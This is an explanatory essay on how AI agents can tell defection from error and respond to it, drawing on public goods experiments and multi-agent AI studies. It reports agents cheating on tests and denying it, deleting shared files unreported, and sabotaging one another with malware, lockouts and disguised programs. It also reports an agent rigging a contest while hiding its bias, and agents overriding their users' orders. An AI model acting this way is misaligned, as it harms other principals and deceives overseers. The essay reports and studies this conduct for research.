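# How AI agents should respond when another agent defects from a settled group norm

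## What counts as defecting from a settled norm, and what responses are open to an agent?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as editing code, spending money and posting messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents of different principals increasingly work in the same places. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the examples of marketing agents that compete for attention on social media and of MoltBook, a platform where people's personal agents interact. Nobody can give orders to every agent in such places, so the agents rely heavily on norms about who does what. Sooner or later an agent will break one, and the others will have to decide whether and how to respond. Their response should depend first on whether the breach was a defection.

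### What makes a norm settled

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines social norms by what people expect of one another. The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, contains the formal version. Take a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but all could gain together. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

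- Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to S.
- Each prefers to follow R, provided that she believes (a) that enough others follow it and (b) that enough others expect her to follow it. Some people need more than (b): they must also believe that the others may punish or reward them.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation, belief (b) is a normative expectation, and the preference is conditional on both. Someone who would follow the rule whatever others did has a moral rule or a habit. A person has neither if she would break the rule whenever other people's conduct didn't force her to follow it.

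On this definition a norm can exist without anyone currently following it, because people may hold the conditional preference while their expectations go unmet. A settled norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a group also follow, expect others to follow, and think others ought to follow. Bicchieri adds that people expect conformity because they have seen it over a long period, and that in a small group practically every member should hold the conditional preference, though a new or unimportant norm needs far fewer. Requiring that most members really do think others ought to comply is stricter than Bicchieri's account, which allows for norms that most people privately dislike and follow only because each believes the rest approve. It makes sense to exclude such norms here, because enforcing them has no obvious benefit for the group.

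*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adopts Bicchieri's definition for AI agents. The definition can apply even if a program has no beliefs or preferences in the ordinary sense, because Bicchieri treats both as dispositions to act. A counterfactual question can reveal these dispositions, such as whether a person would keep telling the truth if she found that everyone else lied. A developer can test an agent in the same way by showing it a log in which the others have stopped complying and watching what it does next.

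Putting a rule in every agent's prompt is not enough to make it a settled norm, because the agents must also expect one another to comply. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, every agent received written rules, some adapted from Meta's advertising policies. But half of each population consisted of agents that the researchers had either trained on harmful data or prompted to misbehave, so an agent had little reason to expect the others to comply.

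Not every shared rule is a social norm. If four agents agree on how to name their files, an agent that uses other names mostly makes trouble for itself. Bicchieri classes such rules as conventions because following them does not conflict with self-interest. Defection becomes a problem when following a rule does conflict with an agent's self-interest.

### The shared test suite

Four coding agents, A, B, C and D, work for four different principals and rely on the same test suite, a set of automatic checks that catches faults in their code. Each agent has 20 minutes an hour that it can give to the suite or keep for its own principal's work. Every minute an agent gives saves each of the four agents, including itself, 0.4 minutes. The settled norm is that every agent gives the full 20 minutes.

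This is a public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping its tokens but all gain most if everyone contributes. The numbers match those that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used with groups of four people and 20 tokens each. An agent *i* that gives *g*<sub>i</sub> minutes ends the hour with

20 − *g*<sub>i</sub> + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

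An agent that contributes one more minute gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from that minute, a net gain of 0.6. In any game where a contributed unit returns less than 1 to the giver and more than 1 to the group, contributing leaves the giver worse off and the group better off.

| Agents that give 20 | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | All four together |
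|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A has a clear incentive to stop giving. If it stops while the others continue, it goes from 32 minutes to 44, and B, C and D each drop from 32 to 24. A gains 12 minutes, but the others lose 24 in total, and those losses ultimately fall on their three principals, who may never look at the log.

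With one defector, the norm still benefits those who keep it, since each has 24 minutes instead of the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. A second defector leaves them with 16, less than they would have without the norm. A single defection can therefore do more harm than taking eight minutes from each of the others, because it also weakens their expectation that others will comply, on which their own compliance depends. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns a game of mixed motives into one of coordination, in which doing one's part is the best choice if enough others do theirs. Someone who stops expecting that is back in the original game, where giving nothing always leaves them better off.

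### Breaches that are not defections

An agent defects when it breaks a settled norm for its own or its principal's gain, although it could have complied. Suppose the log shows that A gave nothing this hour. B, C and D have each lost their eight minutes whatever the reason, but whether a sanction would be just depends on whether A could have complied and whether it held back for gain. A sanction on an agent that did not defect is a false sanction.

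A may have failed to comply without choosing to gain by it. It may have made an error, such as spending its 20 minutes on an outdated copy of the suite or misreading the schedule, or it may have been unable to comply because its server was down. Bicchieri expects some such errors even among people who fully intend to follow a norm, and she distinguishes them from the opportunistic violations that also occur wherever following a norm requires some sacrifice.

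Open dissent looks worse than an error because it is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* distinguishes principled lawbreaking from ordinary crime by motive. The principled lawbreaker means to protest against a law or practice that she sincerely, and perhaps mistakenly, believes to be unjust. In the test suite example, A would be dissenting if it announced that the suite tests the wrong things and that it will stop maintaining the suite until the group reconsiders. But A would also gain 12 minutes by stopping. If it spent its 20 minutes on some other shared task, the others would have much better evidence that it was not acting for that gain.

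The hardest of these cases is an agent that breaks the norm on its principal's orders. Suppose A's principal never accepted the norm and has told A to contribute nothing. A then breaks the norm for its principal's gain. It could technically have complied, but only by disobeying its principal, so it is more sensible to say that A has not defected. Whether the principal has defected depends on what it agreed to. A principal that accepted the norm, enjoyed the savings and then ordered A to stop contributing has defected through its agent. One that refused from the start has broken no agreement, even if it still gains 44 minutes an hour from an arrangement that others sustain. Either way, the dispute is with the principal, and penalizing A does some good only if the principal notices.

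Putnam (1988) describes a diplomatic negotiator as a player at two tables, with foreign counterparts at one and the people he represents at the other. He distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a rational egoist goes back on his word, from involuntary defection, in which an agent cannot deliver because those at home did not ratify the deal. In one of his examples, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused. Putnam warns that a strategic negotiator may pass off voluntary defection as involuntary. An AI agent can easily do the same by writing "my principal forbids it", and other agents may mistake either kind of defection for the other.

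An agent can also harm the others without breaking the norm. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could create a debt by offering help. They evaded the norm of reciprocity by avoiding situations where it applied. An agent that arranged its working hours so that suite maintenance never fell due would be doing much the same. The remedy is probably a better rule, since the existing one gives nobody grounds for a sanction.

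### Five responses

When an agent has good reason to think that another has defected, it can respond in five ways.

A *sanction* is a penalty imposed on an agent for breaking a norm. For example, B might put A's jobs at the back of the test queue. If B also loses time or takes on risk by doing this, the sanction is called costly punishment.

*Forgiveness* means resuming cooperation with a known defector without exacting the full penalty. It presupposes that the forgiver knows of the defection.

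*Exclusion* means refusing to deal with a defector, or removing it from the group. In the test-suite case, if the others lock A out, A falls from 44 minutes to 20, but B, C and D stay at 24 because A wasn't contributing to their savings. They gain nothing in that hour from exclusion alone. Exclusion can help by discouraging others from defecting or by making room for an agent that will contribute, but B, C and D each lose the eight minutes that a reformed A would have brought them.

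*Escalation to humans* means passing the evidence and the decision to a responsible person, who might be the agent's own principal, the defector's principal, or whoever runs the shared repository. An agent that informs a human but then punishes the defector on its own authority has not escalated, because it still made the decision itself.

*Absorbing the cost* means continuing to comply after a defection without responding to or reporting it. B gives its 20 minutes, ends with 24 and says nothing. For an hour or two this can look exactly like forgiveness. But a forgiven defector can know that the others noticed, whereas A learns from the silence only that defecting worked.

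Research on people sorts responses a little differently. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate verbal confrontation, gossip, ostracism and doing nothing. Ostracism is exclusion, and doing nothing is close to absorbing the cost. How to classify confrontation and gossip depends on their effect on A. A message from B asking A why it gave nothing is an inquiry, and becomes a sanction only when it leaves A worse off. Gossip to C and D is a sanction if it lowers A's standing with them. On a platform that removes reported agents, a report is a step towards exclusion. Ye and Steinhardt simulated such a platform, where a removed agent earned nothing from then on.

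People often combine responses. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), Molho, Tybur and colleagues had 257 Dutch participants report the norm violations they encountered over two weeks. Participants gossiped in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some participants must have responded to the same offence in at least two of these ways.

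Agents can also combine most of the five, though often only in sequence. A mild sanction is naturally followed by forgiveness, and exclusion by readmission. An agent can suspend its dealings with A until a human decides, as long as the suspension is easy to undo. It can also keep giving its 20 minutes while it waits, which does not count as absorbing the cost because it has reported the matter. It cannot hand over the decision and also settle the penalty itself. Absorbing the cost cannot be combined with any of the others, because an agent that responds or reports is no longer just absorbing the cost.

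B could respond to A's defection by also giving nothing, a common reaction that doesn't fit the list well. This sanctions A by taking eight minutes from it, but it also takes eight minutes each from C and D, who did nothing wrong, and it earns B 12. A and B then have 36 each, and C and D have 16 each. B looks like a second defector to anyone who reads the log later. Many people behave roughly this way, as conditional cooperators whose contributions rise and fall with those of others.

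### The wronged party and the bystander

B, C and D are wronged parties, because each of them loses eight minutes when A defects. A fifth agent that reads the same log but never uses the suite is a bystander. It has lost nothing and has no claim to compensation, and it probably knows less about what A had agreed to.

Molho and colleagues found that, among people, victims and observers reported similar urges to punish, but victims were much more likely to confront the offender. Confrontation was rarer still when a stranger had wronged another stranger. It seems that bystanders in daily life are willing to disapprove but mostly leave the offender alone.

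That reticence has a drawback, because a wronged party is a poor judge of its own case, and a rival is a worse one. In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, agents compete for the same users' votes, so any agent gains when a competitor is removed, guilty or not. The badly trained agents there filed many more false reports than the well-trained ones. In the test-suite case, nobody gains directly from A's removal, so an accusation from B deserves somewhat more trust than it would in a market.

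### Why a response is itself a public good

Suppose B can bring A back into compliance with a single response that takes *c* minutes, and that A would otherwise keep defecting for another *h* hours. B, C and D each gain 8*h* minutes from A's return, though only B has spent any time. If *c* is less than 8*h*, B gains by acting, but it would gain more if C acted instead. If *c* is between 8*h* and 24*h*, the response saves the three of them more time than it takes, but none of them gains by responding alone. For example, with one hour left, a 10-minute response would save the three agents 24 minutes in total but only 8 minutes each, so none of them will respond if each considers only its own principal's time.

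If A's minutes count as well, A loses 12 for every hour in which it complies again, so the four agents together gain time only when *c* is below 12*h*. A response with a higher *c* can still save the wronged parties time, but it takes more of the group's time than it restores. This calculation leaves out the effect on agents that might have defected later, which is often a better reason to respond but is harder to quantify.

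An agent that complies with a norm but leaves others to enforce it is a second-order free-rider. C and D may be doing this even if they give their full 20 minutes every hour, and a log of contributions won't show it. In a group of purely selfish players who will not meet again, nobody would pay to punish anyone. Fehr and Gächter point out that the option to punish should then make no difference to contributions, but their experiments contradict this prediction.

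One possible reason is that people also hold norms about enforcement, which researchers call metanorms. Mathew (2017) studied the Turkana of Kenya, among whom informal sanctions by peers sustain participation in dangerous raids and battles with other groups. In experiments with short invented stories, her subjects wanted to see both second-order free riders and people who sanctioned irresponsibly punished. So B can err by leaving the sanctioning to C or by sanctioning badly. What counts as sanctioning badly differs from place to place. Eriksson and colleagues found that people considered gossip more appropriate in countries where they considered physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate. An agent that joins a group whose norms it did not help to make therefore has to learn both the norm and the response that the members will accept as fair.

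## How can an agent tell defection from error or conflicting instructions?

Before it responds to a suspicious log entry, an agent has to determine whether a breach occurred, who committed it, whether that agent meant to, and whether the norm covered the case. A mistake about any of these can lead to a false sanction. If the agent is 90% sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, it is only 66% sure (0.9⁴) that the other agent defected.

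*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The cache's records may show which agent deleted the file, but neither the records nor the missing file shows whether the agent knew the file was in use, or whether the teams had a rule about deleting one another's files.

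Concealment is some evidence of intent, because an agent that made an honest mistake has little reason to hide it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. Only 25 of the cases involve both overreach and deception, so an agent that hides nothing may still have acted deliberately.

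### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that agents in the test-suite group defect in 5% of the hours they work, and that B runs a detector for missing contributions. It raises an alarm in 90% of the hours in which an agent defects and in 5% of the hours in which an agent complies. In 2,000 hours of work, the detector will catch 90 of the 100 defections and raise false alarms in 95 of the 1,900 hours of compliance. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or 49%, will be correct, so if B sanctioned on every alarm, it would be wrong slightly more often than right.

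The same calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

The odds of defection start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. One alarm raises the odds to 18 to 19, which is the 49% probability given above. A second independent alarm raises them to 324 to 19, or 94%. If the second check finds nothing, the probability drops to 9%.

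How sure B needs to be depends on how bad a false sanction is compared with a missed defection. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) cites the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If a false sanction is ten times as bad as a missed defection, B should act only when the probability of defection is above 10/11, or 91%. B needs two alarms to reach that threshold. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which raises the threshold to 99%, and two alarms are not enough to reach it.

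These results depend heavily on the 5% base rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives the highest, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With B's detector, those rates would lead to very different conclusions from the same alarm:

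| Rate of defection | Probability after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 13% | 72% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 8.0% | 61% | 97% |
| 18.6% | 80% | 99% |
| 62.8% | 97% | 99.8% |

These rates are at best a starting point, because cheating on a test scenario is not the same as breaking a group's norm and because the rates change with the agent's situation. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted cybersecurity tasks, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure for it. For B, that would lower the probability that one alarm means defection from 90% to 63%. Seeing other agents cheat matters even more. In the 256-agent networks of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. One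 alarm would mean defection with probability 93% for an agent with a cheating neighbour and 27% for an agent without one.

Judging an agent by its model is also unfair to agents that behave well. If A runs on a model with a 62.8% rate but never defects, the detector still falsely flags it in one hour out of 20, and each time B will be 97% sure that A defected. Once A has a record of its own in the group, that record is better evidence.

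### Why more alarms cannot reveal a motive

So far we have assumed that every real breach is a defection. Suppose instead that agents defect in 5% of hours and break the norm innocently in another 5%, because of an error, an outage or an order from their principal. The detector looks for missing contributions, so it catches 90% of both. After one alarm, the probability of defection is now 33%, and after two independent alarms it is still only 49%. Further alarms cannot raise it above 50%, because they are only evidence that the contribution is missing. To tell the two apart, B needs evidence that would look different if A had defected than if A's server had failed.

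Innocent breaches may well be common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, which means doing more than the user wanted, and 6.0% as reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Nobody verified the reports, and people post about what annoys them, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, overeagerness is often closer to error than to defection.

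### Why a copy makes a poor second witness

Two alarms are independent if, once we know whether A defected, the result of one gives no further information about the result of the other. If C runs on the same language model as B, reads the same log and agrees that A defected, C's agreement adds little evidence, because anything that misled B probably misled C too.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike such copies are. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for a branch of their code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more, but still much less than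 people do.

If C repeats B's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the probability of defection after two alarms is 63%, compared with 94% if C always judges independently. If C repeats B only a tenth of the time, the probability is 86%. If C always repeats B, the second alarm adds no information and the probability is 49%, the same as after one alarm.

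A different model makes a better witness, unless it reads the same faulty log. Checking another source, such as A's own server records, is more useful, as is giving more weight to witnesses that have been right before.

B also needs to know how accurate its detector is. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead builds into each task opportunities to cheat in ways a program can detect. The test-suite group could similarly plant known breaches among ordinary hours and count how many the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

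### How people punish on doubtful evidence

People do not necessarily punish less when they have less reliable information about what others did. Grechenig and colleagues put 192 people, mostly students in Bonn, into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, with the same payoffs as in the test-suite example. After each round, every player saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. In most groups, players could then pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player. The figures were always right in some groups. In others, the computer replaced each figure with a random wrong one either 10% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. With 10% noise, a player who had given all 20 tokens appeared to have given fewer than 10 in 5% of cases, the same as the false-alarm rate of B's detector.

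The last column shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved in the second half of the experiment. 0% means that nobody contributed or punished, and 100% means that everyone contributed fully and nobody punished.

| Figures correct | Punishment allowed | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Average contribution | Gain achieved, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
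| 100% | yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 69% |
| 90% | yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% | yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 8% |
| 50% | no | – | 8.8 | 34% |

Players who saw figures that were wrong half the time punished about twice as often as players who saw accurate ones, though a little more mildly each time. This contradicted the hypothesis that noise would make people more reluctant to punish. Players who saw the inaccurate figures would have earned more if nobody had been able to punish. With 10% noise, contributions stayed high, but the groups were no longer clearly better off than groups without punishment.

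Mistaken punishment also did harm. Players who had contributed less than average gave more after being punished, but those who had contributed the average or more gave less, by about half a token for each punishment point. This reaction was much the same whether or not the figures were accurate.

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested whether a longer game would solve the problem. Their groups of three played 50 rounds, and in each round a player either contributed all 20 tokens or kept them. In the noisy groups, a contributor's public record wrongly showed no contribution 10% of the time, while a non-contributor's record was always right. Players in some groups could not punish each other. In other groups, each token a player spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and in the rest it took 6.

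| Punishment | Earnings per round, accurate records | Earnings per round, noisy records | Average contribution, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 for 1 | 23.7 | 19.1 | 9.6 |
| 6 for 1 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 16.0 |

When records were sometimes wrong, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but left people poorer than no punishment did. This loss was significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison of group averages. Strong punishment raised contributions enough to roughly offset its cost. Punished contributors were again less likely to contribute in the next round. The drop was somewhat smaller for those whose contributions had been recorded wrongly, perhaps because they could see why they had been punished.

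As a group follows its norm more closely, a larger share of its accusations are false, unless its monitoring also improves. With ordinary punishment, players contributed 48% of the time, and about 8% of the records of defection were for players who had contributed. With strong punishment, players contributed 80% of the time, and that share rose to about 29%.

In both experiments the players were anonymous and the computer changed their order between rounds, so they couldn't wait for a second bad record of the same person, as agents with a permanent log can. The results are therefore strong evidence against sanctioning on a single doubtful signal, but weaker evidence against sanctions in a group that can accumulate proof. Grechenig and colleagues recommend high standards of proof and argue against the common compromise of a milder sanction when the evidence is weak. They think a group should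 impose the sanction that works if it has enough information, and none if it doesn't.

Who decides whether to punish may also matter. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, third parties could punish one player for taking from another, and they did respond to the quality of the evidence. The games differ too much to compare directly, but the result fits the suspicion that a wronged party is a poor judge of its own case. In Ambrus and Greiner's later *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (2019), groups voted on each punishment. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, even when players saw one another's contributions imperfectly.

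### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the experiments with people, the norm was clear to everyone. But in August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents whose orders could not all be carried out. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, but each was told to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

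No agent had defected when the conflict began, because each was following its orders and no settled norm determined who could change the program. Yet Anthropic found that every model it tested quickly assumed the others were impeding its work on purpose.

An agent whose files keep being overwritten may be dealing with a saboteur, or with a colleague who has been told to install something else. Both would overwrite the files, so even repeated overwriting is weak evidence of sabotage.

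The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's, using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the machine and deployed self-replicating malware. A single misread move can set off the same kind of retaliation spiral in repeated games. The retaliation made the original mistake harder to correct, because after the first attack an agent looking for evidence of hostility would have found plenty of real sabotage. Some agents also disguised their programs as another agent's, so anyone who trusted the label would have blamed the wrong agent.

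Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to a blog post by the company Hyrax, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

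An agent that ends a run in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

The agents could reach truces once they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised in notes or in the messages attached to their code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Asking a human leaves the choice of language to someone with the authority to make it.

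In several runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest over which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The losing agents conceded gracefully and gave up their users' instructions. If those instructions had come from three different principals, the agents would have overruled two of them without consulting them.

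### Would a question have changed the outcome?

Anthropic reports no version of the experiment in which agents had to ask before they acted, so there is no direct evidence on whether asking first prevents attacks. But each agent knew its own orders from the start, and truces eventually became possible because agents recognised that their orders conflicted. A message stating one's own orders and asking for the others' would have revealed the conflict within minutes. This would probably have prevented many of the attacks, at least among models that were later able to recognise such a conflict.

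Asking a question would not have made the agents' orders compatible. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, so they might have read the answer and carried on. Besides asking, the agents would have needed to stop work and then take the conflict to a human.

An agent also can't take every answer at face value. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, models said the rule-breaking was wrong less than half the time when a user challenged them. A confession is therefore good evidence of defection, but a denial is only weak evidence against it.

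A question is most useful when it asks for something B can check. Suppose an innocent agent can back up its explanation nine times out of ten, for instance with a server record of an outage, and a defector can do so only one time in ten. If a single alarm has put the probability of defection at 49%, a supported answer lowers it to about 10%, and a failure to provide one raises it to about 90%. One message is therefore nearly as informative as a second independent check by the detector, which would move the probability to 9% or 94%. It can also separate a defection from an innocent breach, which the detector cannot do. If A claims only that its principal forbade it to contribute, B should hardly change its estimate until the principal confirms the order.

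## Does costly punishment keep a norm alive?

Suppose B has checked A's server records and is confident that A defected. B must now judge whether a penalty would get A to comply again, and whether that would be worth the minutes the penalty takes. Since the 1990s, economists have studied how people handle this problem, often in games with the same payoffs as the test-suite example.

### Contributions with and without punishment

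Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four for all ten rounds, and others joined a new random group each round. When punishment was possible, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign up to ten penalty points to each of them. Every point cut the target's income for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later points cost more, bringing the total for ten points to 30 tokens.

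| Average contribution, out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced it, before anyone had used it, so the threat alone was enough to raise them.

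The further a player's contribution fell below the rest of the group's, the more heavily the others punished that player. Someone in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two-thirds of that round's income. When players in fixed groups were punished after they had kept some of their tokens, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

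Punishment lowered the groups' incomes at first. In fixed groups, incomes were higher with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and about 20% higher in the last round. In groups that changed every round, incomes were higher with punishment only in the last two rounds.

In 2002 the same two economists published a follow-up with a simpler price: each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. No two players met more than once, so nobody could profit later from having reformed a defector. Cooperation still flourished when players could punish and collapsed when they couldn't. Paying to punish someone for no material gain is called altruistic punishment, and the experiment suggested that people do it largely out of anger. An AI agent may have nothing that works like anger, in which case its willingness to punish has to come from its training or instructions.

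### What it costs to deter one agent

If each minute that B, C and D spend on punishment takes 3 minutes from A, they can make defection worse for A than complying. A gains 12 minutes by giving nothing, so they must spend more than 4 minutes in total to outweigh that gain. If they spend 5, A loses 15 and ends the hour with 29 minutes, compared with 32 if it had complied. If A expects this penalty every time, it has no reason to defect, and the others never have to spend those minutes.

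Now suppose A has already defected, and a 5-minute penalty will make it comply from the next hour on. B, C and D will then each regain 8 minutes an hour. The table shows each agent's net gain after A has complied again for one hour.

| Who pays the 5 minutes | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C equally | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| All three equally | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

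Each agent gains by paying alone but gains more if the others pay, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose the three agents decide at the same moment, without communicating, and only one hour's savings are at stake. If each punishes with probability 21%, none can do better by changing its own odds, because punishing brings 3 minutes for certain and waiting brings 8 minutes with probability 37.5%, which also averages 3 minutes. All three then wait 49% of the time. With ten hours of savings at stake, each punishes with probability 75%, and all three wait only 2% of the time. But two or three of them will then usually spend time on the same penalty.

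### Groups that people choose to join

People might avoid groups that punish, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished. Gürerk tested this with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in an experiment first published in 2006 and described in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007). The 84 participants played 30 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, they chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could do neither. Each punishment again cost the punisher 1 and the punished member 3.

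At first only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions, and its members earned less on average than those in the other group (38.1 tokens versus 44.4). But from the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them. By the last round 93% of participants had chosen sanctions and gave an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few who remained in the other group gave nothing.

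At the beginning, only about 15% of players gave generously and punished low contributors. Most newcomers then copied them, with 63% starting to punish as soon as they moved to the group with sanctions. They would have earned more by contributing fully and leaving the punishment to others, but this advantage shrank over time. By the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't.

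Punishers lose payoff only when there is someone to punish. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models this by subtracting a fixed amount from each punisher's payoff for every defector in its group. As the number of defectors grows, punishers fall further behind cooperators who don't punish, and the two do equally well when nobody defects.

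Gürerk also tested rewards and punishment separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward. In a group that could only reward, cooperation started fairly high and then declined. In another version, participants first saw the results of earlier games. They were less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on early punishment. Whoever runs a shared repository could easily show new agents a similar history.

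These participants could change groups every round, though, and the group without sanctions lost nearly all its members. An agent whose principal has assigned it to a repository usually can't leave, so the agents there may need some other way to share the burden of enforcement.

### Making everyone share the cost

One proposal is to punish those who fail to punish. Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) simulated 20 players who could cheat to gain 3 points, which made each of the others lose 1. Anyone who saw a player cheat could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. Over 100 generations, strategies that scored higher became more common. A norm against cheating became partly established in only one run out of five, and in two runs cheating was common and almost nobody punished it. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players could also punish anyone who had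 seen cheating and not punished it. With the metanorm, the norm became established in all five runs.

That result is fragile. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and found that they could get the opposite outcome by running it longer or slightly changing its parameters.

In the test-suite example, metanorms quickly shrink the temptation to free-ride but never reduce it to zero, which helps explain both why they are attractive and why they don't fully solve the problem. If B, C and D share the 5-minute penalty, each spends 1.67 minutes. An agent that refuses saves that time, so the others can deter it by spending a little over 0.56 minutes. Refusing to help with that second penalty would save at most about 0.56 minutes, and the others can deter that by spending 0.19. At this ratio, each further level of enforcement takes a third as much time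 as the one before.

Another approach is pool punishment, in which group members contribute to enforcement in advance. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, modelled players who contributed to a fund for punishing defectors before they knew whether anyone would defect. In the test-suite group, each of the four agents could contribute 1.25 minutes an hour, which would provide the 5 minutes needed for a penalty. The group could then identify second-order free-riders from the log, even in hours when all four maintained the suite.

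The group gives up time for that protection even when nobody defects. With a fee of 1.25 minutes, each of four compliant agents ends the hour with 30.75 minutes instead of 32. In the model, pool punishment prevailed over punishment by individuals only if the fund was also used to punish those who hadn't contributed to it. The players then gave up some income in return for more stable cooperation.

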